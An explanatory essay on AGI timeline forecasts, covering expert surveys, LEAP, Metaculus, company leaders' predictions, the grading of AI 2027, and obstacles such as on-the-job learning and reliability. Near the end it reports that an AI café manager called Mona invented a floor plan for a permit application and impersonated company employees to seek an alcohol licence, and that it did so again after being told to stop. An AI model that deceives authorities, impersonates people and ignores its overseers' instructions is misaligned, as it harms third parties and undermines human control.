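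The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but that probably doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier and evidently changed many minds. Still, shifts this large aren't always a response to news. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a median of 2060, much like the 2016 group, but people who had also answered in 2016 had moved from 2062 to 2076.

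The median also depends on how analysts process the answers. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of dates and probabilities, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 30%, 5% and 5%. The average is 42%, but the middle answer is 30%. For the 2016 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives a median of 2058 and Grace and colleagues give 2061, presumably because they processed the answers differently.

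### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The same survey's median date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every job, was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. In all three published rounds, the median for jobs was more than sixty years later than the median for tasks, even though a job is a set of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they describe differences in how they asked the two questions. People who got the question about jobs first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more distant than reading the phrase "every task". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review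 of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although both questions told them to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself. It also suggests that they may not have thought very carefully.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and their median was 17 years away, or 2040. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and their median was 34 years away, or 2057. That difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But even the later date was earlier than the combined 2022 median, so the shift was real.

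Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending those answers at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for full automation of labour, which is a reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116.

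Both milestones include everything people do, so neither date is a forecast of partly general AI. Respondents' answers about 39 narrower tasks are more relevant. In 2023 they gave 33 of these tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and folding laundry, at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the panel whose strict definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, collects forecasts every month from the same 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In the early results, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they were surveyed.

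In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

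If AGI arrives this century, experts think it is as likely as not to arrive by 2050. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. News stories could easily omit the condition and present 50% as the overall chance.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
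| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% chance by 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is likewise 40%.

The calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century, with conditional dates of 2060, 2040 and 2050. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, but no expert gave both answers. Working out each person's overall median first could give a somewhat different date from 2057.

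Panellists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, weeks after the wave opened and before it had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. METR's November results imply a horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, though on different tasks.

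If these experts underestimated progress on a measurable indicator by about three years, their dates for AGI may also be too late. But someone could accept the faster trend and still expect AGI around 2050, because software tasks with clear goals are a small part of what the panel's definition requires.

The panel's expectations of AI's importance have risen slightly. On a scale of technological importance where 7 means "technology of the decade" and 8 means "technology of the century", experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

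### A vote share reported as a probability

One of the panel's early questions led to a dispute over what the answers meant. Panellists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%.

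The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who expects 23% of the vote has almost no chance of winning. One panellist might answer 23% because they think the world in 2030 will look ambiguous and about a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might give the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

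After readers pointed out an error in the wording, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also complained that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. A co-author replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That is a fair defence of the voting procedure, but the labels could still have influenced people's idea of what slow progress looks like.

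### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus has two long-running questions close to this subject, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and the harder *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Anyone can forecast, and more than 1,800 people have answered each. The median forecasts have moved both earlier and later over the past two years.

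| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | October 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The latest Metaculus median for general AI is 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than the median in February 2025. Since 22 months have passed, the expected wait has shrunk from a little over five years to three years and four months. The forecasters are still very uncertain. In October 2026, they collectively gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

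In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general AI system by December 2026. This October, they gave a 25% chance that one would arrive before 23 September 2026, although that date had already passed. Some may have left old forecasts unchanged, while others may think an existing system would qualify if somebody ran all the tests on it.

80,000 Hours considers the definition of general AI too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because it includes nothing about long projects. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The people who choose to answer also seem unusually interested in AI, which may lead them to predict earlier dates.

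Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains part of the difference. But Samotsvety's members also already thought AI was important, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference came from their knowledge and how much from the views they started with.

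### What company leaders say

The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates for AGI. By April 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted leaders at the most advanced laboratories among the credible forecasters who expected it in one to four years.

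These leaders rarely mean the same thing by AGI. Amodei's "powerful AI" is a very demanding standard, while Brockman declared "the AGI era" without giving a standard. One company can therefore announce that AGI has arrived while another is still waiting for it, even if their models are about equally good.

Predicting AGI within a few years helps company leaders raise money and recruit staff, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. On the other hand, company leaders see models months before anyone else. In Fortune (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that even if the leaders are too optimistic about dates, the prospect of AGI deserves the kind of planning that governments would do for another giant pandemic.

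The leaders' record is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September. Four were wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

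The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These five predictions were chosen because they attracted attention, so they can't establish an error rate. Some were also further off than others. Amodei's prediction about coding was late but roughly on course, at least for his own company, since Anthropic said by July 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of its code. The prediction about radiologists was further off, as they are still working.

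### How past forecasts turned out

AI's reputation for broken promises comes largely from the years between 1956 and 1973. The scientists in Michie's survey who said human-level computers were about 20 years away were plainly wrong. Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate how extreme the early predictions were, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. In 2016 he predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as AI able to do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker, and by that definition he was right.

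Short-term forecasts are easier to grade. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that the researchers had put six too early and six too late. This even split is consistent with well-calibrated 50% dates. But researchers soon underestimated language models. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

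AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It, and it did so in July 2025. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast from more than a thousand researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026.

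Those results, except the LEAP forecast and the Olympiad odds, come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd had considered himself an optimist, and people had accused him of believing company hype, but he had mostly underestimated progress too.

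| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
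| AI solving a Millennium Prize problem | 7% chance by the end of 2027 (Todd) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. He also underrated small gains in low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20% on the curve that such scores tend to follow.

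The mistakes in the table are less independent than they seem. If a forecaster wrongly assumes that progress will slow down, every benchmark forecast based on that assumption will be too low. The misses show that many people underestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026, but not that the same people will underestimate it in the next period. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

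By his rule of thumb, what company leaders expect in six months takes 6 to 18 months. Applying the same factor of one to three to their forecasts of one to four years gives 1 to 12 years, or roughly 2027 to 2038. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long, and a leader whose forecast for the next model is only a few months too early could be far more wrong about AGI.

### The grade for AI 2027

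*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each measurable prediction for 2025 with what had happened, scoring it 1 if events had moved at exactly the predicted pace and 0.5 if they had moved half as fast. Using these scores, they estimated that events overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to 70–90%.

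The results behind this average vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the best score had risen by only 2.5 points by mid-2025, against a forecast of 13. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. The company's value reached the predicted $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Forecasters in a separate survey of predictions for 2025 also overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

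METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind the scenario, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. It correctly predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that personal assistants able to order food or manage a spreadsheet would struggle to attract users.

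Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% to shift the later part of the story, but this assumes that the remaining steps will run late by the same proportion. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for that, they moved the period from full coding automation to superintelligence so that it fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, METR's work at Anthropic had led them to move their dates earlier again.

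The scenario depicted one of the fastest futures that anyone had described in detail, so even 65–90% of its pace is much faster than most surveys implied. By September 2026, one quantity had overtaken the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion at that point.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone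 who published a new date gave an earlier one than before.

The doubts of 2025 were mainly about reliability. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said people were lengthening their timelines "as they realise how jagged AI performance is" (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). GPT-5 was in line with the trend but disappointed the public. Agents made too many mistakes for most people to use them, and a popular series of interviews had suggested that they would need to become a hundred times more reliable or learn on the job before they could do important work.

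In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how quickly expectations changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after using newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had just finished a video explaining why timelines were getting longer, which he now calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved learning on the job or the other supposed obstacles, but models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself.

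Opinion can change faster than the technology because a small improvement in reliability per step has a large effect on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake 36% of the time, and most people would give up on it. At 99.5% per step, it will finish without a mistake 78% of the time. Someone who tries the agent before and after this improvement will find it far better, although the rate per step rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

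Some forecasters who had been following the trends closely also changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but then decided it would be a decent amount faster. On Metaculus, the median forecast for general AI was still 2033 in February 2026, some time after programmers had become enthusiastic. It has since returned to 2030.

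FutureSearch points out that a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should already have moved it, because the expected change is itself evidence. Long runs of updates in one direction suggest that people adjust too slowly or copy one another. And if careful forecasters can move their dates by two or three years and back again in 18 months, a one-year difference between two of them doesn't mean much.

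### Benchmark forecasts and dependable work

Forecasters who expected fast progress on benchmarks have been right more often than those who didn't. Their record gives some reason to trust their dates for AI that can do general work reliably, but less than it might seem. An invented example shows how much less. Before the 2025 and 2026 results came in, a person might have considered three possibilities, each with a different chance of producing benchmark scores as high as those that followed.

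| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of such high scores | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress on everything | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Fast on clean tasks, slow on messy work | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| Fast on both | 30% | 80% | 46% |

The scores should raise this person's belief in rapid progress on messy work from 30% to 46%. But they don't help distinguish between the last two possibilities, because we would expect the same scores under either. Someone who wants to know whether an AI office assistant is near needs evidence from messy work.

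Wiblin calls the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are rather odd: simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. None has produced a record long enough for forecasters to extrapolate.

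AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, and it is better evidence than a benchmark score because customers spend their own money. But it shows that AI is useful to people who can direct it and correct its mistakes. A company could pay a great deal for AI that it couldn't trust to do its accounts unsupervised.

The outcomes of the few dated forecasts about finished work have so far favoured caution. AI agents did not join the workforce in 2025 in the way Altman had predicted. Anson Ho gave low odds that AI would manage three of his own tasks at Epoch AI by the end of 2026, and those odds still looked reasonable in the autumn. These are only a handful of cases, and Ho thought success so unlikely that a failure would be little evidence of how accurate his later dates are.

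A long record on other subjects doesn't settle the matter either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolved within about a year, and they did worst in Todd's comparison. AI systems now forecast such questions as well as the best people do, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says nobody yet knows how quickly that skill declines as questions become less traditional. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. No one can be well calibrated on the arrival of AGI, because it is a single event that hasn't happened, or at least not in a way people agree on.

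Forecasts about particular jobs can build up a track record much sooner. Ho gave AI an even chance of doing each of his three tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. If employers in many occupations made similar forecasts and tested each new model on the same tasks, they would learn within a few years which forecasters could predict dependable work and not just test scores.

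## Reasons the remaining gap may close slowly

Many people who expect dependable AI workers only after 2030 agree that test scores will keep rising, but they think AI will face obstacles that the tests don't measure. Some of these obstacles would delay partly general AI. Others would delay only AI that can do everything people do. Still others would slow the use of AI in ordinary workplaces, but not its development.

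### Learning on the job

Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become worth the salary, because so much of a job is learning how the organisation works. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay on his site (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that AI could not learn in this way and that this was its main weakness as a worker. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, although short, text-only tasks like these ought to suit a language model. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what he and his audience liked, but the models never improved.

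Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. Nobody learns to play by reading instructions, however good they are. Models do learn a little within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay himself, the model made better suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries don't reliably prevent this loss. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

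Patel therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped that summer, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because automated coding would speed up the research needed to achieve it. Ryan Greenblatt questioned the premise, arguing that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. He said AI is worse at judging its own results and needs more examples, but is improving at both. He also thought most failures had other causes. At the time, AI could not match a programmer given three hours, usually because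 of confusion rather than inexperience.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel describes another answer from AI companies. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, the material it can take into account at once, it might not need any other way to learn. One difficulty is memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Patel uses as an example, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so it would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Newer designs need less memory, but six months of work would include many hours of material.

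The alternative is to put the lessons into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Patel's favourite candidate is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the ordinary model to make the predictions that a copy with a whole session's experience would make. He discussed such methods with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten warned that after several hundred small updates for one customer or task, the model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

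This obstacle would delay full generality, as well as partly general AI in jobs that depend on knowing one company or client well, such as the office assistant's. It matters much less for well-described tasks that a competent stranger could do. An employer could test for it by giving an AI and a new hire the same job for six months and comparing how much each improved. If the AI improved as much as the person without anyone rewriting its instructions, Patel's original argument would be wrong.

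### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the top human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

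Part of his evidence comes from inside the companies, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day at the end of August.

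Progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved the problem anyway. He thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes their models better. Trying thousands of ideas is therefore more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians.

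Patel has not withdrawn his argument about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. He now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he thinks this would produce AI that learns as people do. So he changed his date because he sees a faster way to develop this ability, though nobody has yet worked out how to build it.

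In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that automating AI research will quickly lead to AI that is good at everything. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, which they think requires data from fields outside AI. Someone who held this view before METR's assessment has no reason to drop it now.

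Patel replies that AI researchers can produce better data without expertise in other fields. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the progress than design did, and that most of the gains in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. This is a good answer for general text, but a weaker one for work that leaves few public records, such as settling an awkward insurance claim, because there are few examples to filter.

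### Work that nobody can replay

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score each attempt, and programs can't score most office work. Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) explains that models trained this way on mathematics and code learn on their own to break problems into steps.

Patel adds that developers must also be able to repeat a task many times to train AI on it, a condition that people often overlook. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet computer use has improved much more slowly than coding. Patel thinks this is partly because developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon will block a thousand agents that try to go through its checkout. Developers get round this by building imitations of common websites and applications, and AI may soon be good enough at coding to build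 them cheaply. But no one can build a faithful copy of an election, a court case or the first five years of a business, and the result may take years to arrive.

Patel (2025) had already noted a tension in this approach in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying suppliers to build separate training exercises for browsing the web and for making financial models in Excel, but much of this would be unnecessary if AI were close to learning as people do.

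The best reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. A model that has practised on enough checkable tasks might learn general habits, such as trying another approach after a failure, and use them on tasks that aren't graded. Wiblin considers this one of the biggest open questions in the field and says outsiders know almost nothing about how large the effect is. Patel found a small hint that skills may not carry over so well in an interview with Dario Amodei, who said that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If learning doesn't carry over well from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from spreadsheets to running a company either, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

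### A café, a shop and an event in the park

On the clean, well-described tasks of OpenAI's GDPval, AI graders now prefer a human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI does much worse when it has to run something. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that models now finish with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The AI Village project gives agents goals in the real world, where they have spent too much time planning and not enough acting. Over one to two years, they raised $2,000 for charity, signed up 98 newsletter subscribers and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

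The startup Andon Labs has run the most ambitious experiments, putting AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, an agent called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and instructs two human baristas over Slack. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised the jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and it sometimes failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because once an old order drops out of it, Mona can no longer take that order into account.

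Some of Mona's conduct was worse than forgetful. It invented a floor plan for the seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Employers might forgive a mistake like the gloves, but few would keep a manager who did these things.

The AI-run café in Stockholm sold $10,378 worth of food and drink in its first two months, or about $170 a day, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was getting fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

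The San Francisco shop, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, lost $30,000 of its $94,000 in about three months, mostly on rent. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had earlier forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A German article, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer), says the shop was still losing money in September, though its staff were content.

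The losses alone prove little, because there were only two businesses, neither had a similar human-run business for comparison, and many new cafés fail under human owners. Andon Labs might also have got better results with a different model or a better memory system. The forgotten orders and policies are more informative, since any competent manager would have remembered them, and they are what we would expect if Patel's argument about learning is right.

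A newer test, AA-Briefcase, measures how well models do a month's work in areas such as product management, starting from thousands of disorganised files. Fable completed everything in a task about 3% of the time. Wiblin says AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" on messy work. He regrets that no test can show whether the gap between AI's performance on messy and clean work is growing or shrinking.

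If the gap isn't shrinking, partly general AI will come later for jobs with a lot of messy work, which is most jobs, and full generality will come later still. Wiblin says he would change his mind considerably if one of Andon's shops became profitable in competition with human managers.

### The cost of each extra nine

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving software before he became a prominent sceptic of AI agents. He estimated that useful agents were a decade away, partly because of what he calls the march of nines. As he explained in the October 2025 interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work again. He reckoned that his team got through two or three nines in his five years or so at Tesla.

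The history of self-driving cars supports him. Google began its project in 2009, and Karpathy remembers a faultless demonstration ride in about 2014. But the company, by then called Waymo, didn't open fully driverless rides to the public until 2020, in part of Phoenix. It has since added other cities one at a time. Anyone who took that early ride as a sign that driverless taxis were about to arrive would have been years too early.

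Karpathy's march of nines is compatible with the rapid progress in METR's trend. Under the half-life formula, cutting the failure rate on a given task to a tenth requires a time horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. Each added nine therefore takes 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven. Going from 90% to 99.9% takes a little over two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one. The date AI matches human reliability in a job thus depends on how many nines the job needs.

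Office work often requires less reliability than driving. A car has to act within seconds and can't undo a collision, so one that drives correctly 99% of the time still needs a driver. A report that is right 90% of the time can be quite useful if someone reads it before it goes out. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan said he found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a mistake in a report does less harm than a mistaken purchase. The office assistant's job includes both kinds of work, such as drafting slides and paying suppliers.

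In another respect, office work is harder to automate than driving. Driving is one task with published rules, while each company has its own way of keeping accounts and dealing with difficult customers. An agent that has become highly reliable at one company may therefore be less reliable at the next.

Cotra thinks AI might not have to gain nines of reliability one at a time. She thinks it is still below human level at one or two general skills, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples, and that gaining them would make it more reliable at everything. An agent that caught 90% of its otherwise fatal mistakes would fail a tenth as often on every task, which adds a nine. Epoch's tests, in which models preferred their own output to better human work, suggest that AI could not yet catch its mistakes this well by November.

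Spending more on computation could also make AI somewhat more reliable. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI does METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. An employer could let it spend some 30 times as much on thinking and checking before it became as expensive as a person. But the benefit of extra thinking diminishes, and in 2025 Narayanan had seen no sign that computing power alone could make agents reliable.

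Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines" is the rule that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. This delays partly general AI only if the definition includes unsupervised work where mistakes are serious. Otherwise it mainly delays adoption, because employers wait until they no longer need to check the AI's work. The rule would look wrong for unsupervised office work if failures on a fixed set of such tasks fell a hundredfold in a year.

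### Failing in real workplaces

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. An agent that books travel or handles a company's accounts has to encounter unusual cases before it can learn to deal with them, and many of those cases arise only when it does real work inside an organisation, so developers must wait for them to happen. They must also find customers who will tolerate the mistakes in the meantime, which is harder when the mistakes are expensive.

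Cotra replies that AI may be able to do most of its learning on other tasks. She suggests that an AI that has made ten million attempts at video games might need only 10,000 real examples, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer or an engineer. If a task came up once a month at each of 10,000 companies trying out an agent, collecting 10,000 examples would take a month, while collecting ten million would take more than 80 years.

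She also expects AI companies to put more effort into a very general and flexible system than into polishing products. They might put off building a good personal assistant if it would be much easier after they had automated their research. In that case, outsiders would see mediocre products for years and then a sudden improvement. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks much of the learning has to come from deployment.

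Narayanan named three developments that would change his mind. He would find it very convincing if someone used mostly laboratory work to develop an AI's skill at a real-world task, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also find it very convincing if an agent could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that arrived in 2025 or 2026 and worked well enough for him to want to use it would also shift his view a lot.

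Mona's performance gives each of them a little support. Mona dealt with Swedish permits and wholesalers, presumably without training on running a Stockholm café, so some ability carried over. But it failed at daily ordering, where experience matters most.

Cotra asked how Narayanan would react if AI companies began trusting AI with broad responsibilities, including team leadership, procurement and large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's figure of 26% is a step in that direction, but it covers only research and development, and people supervised the work.

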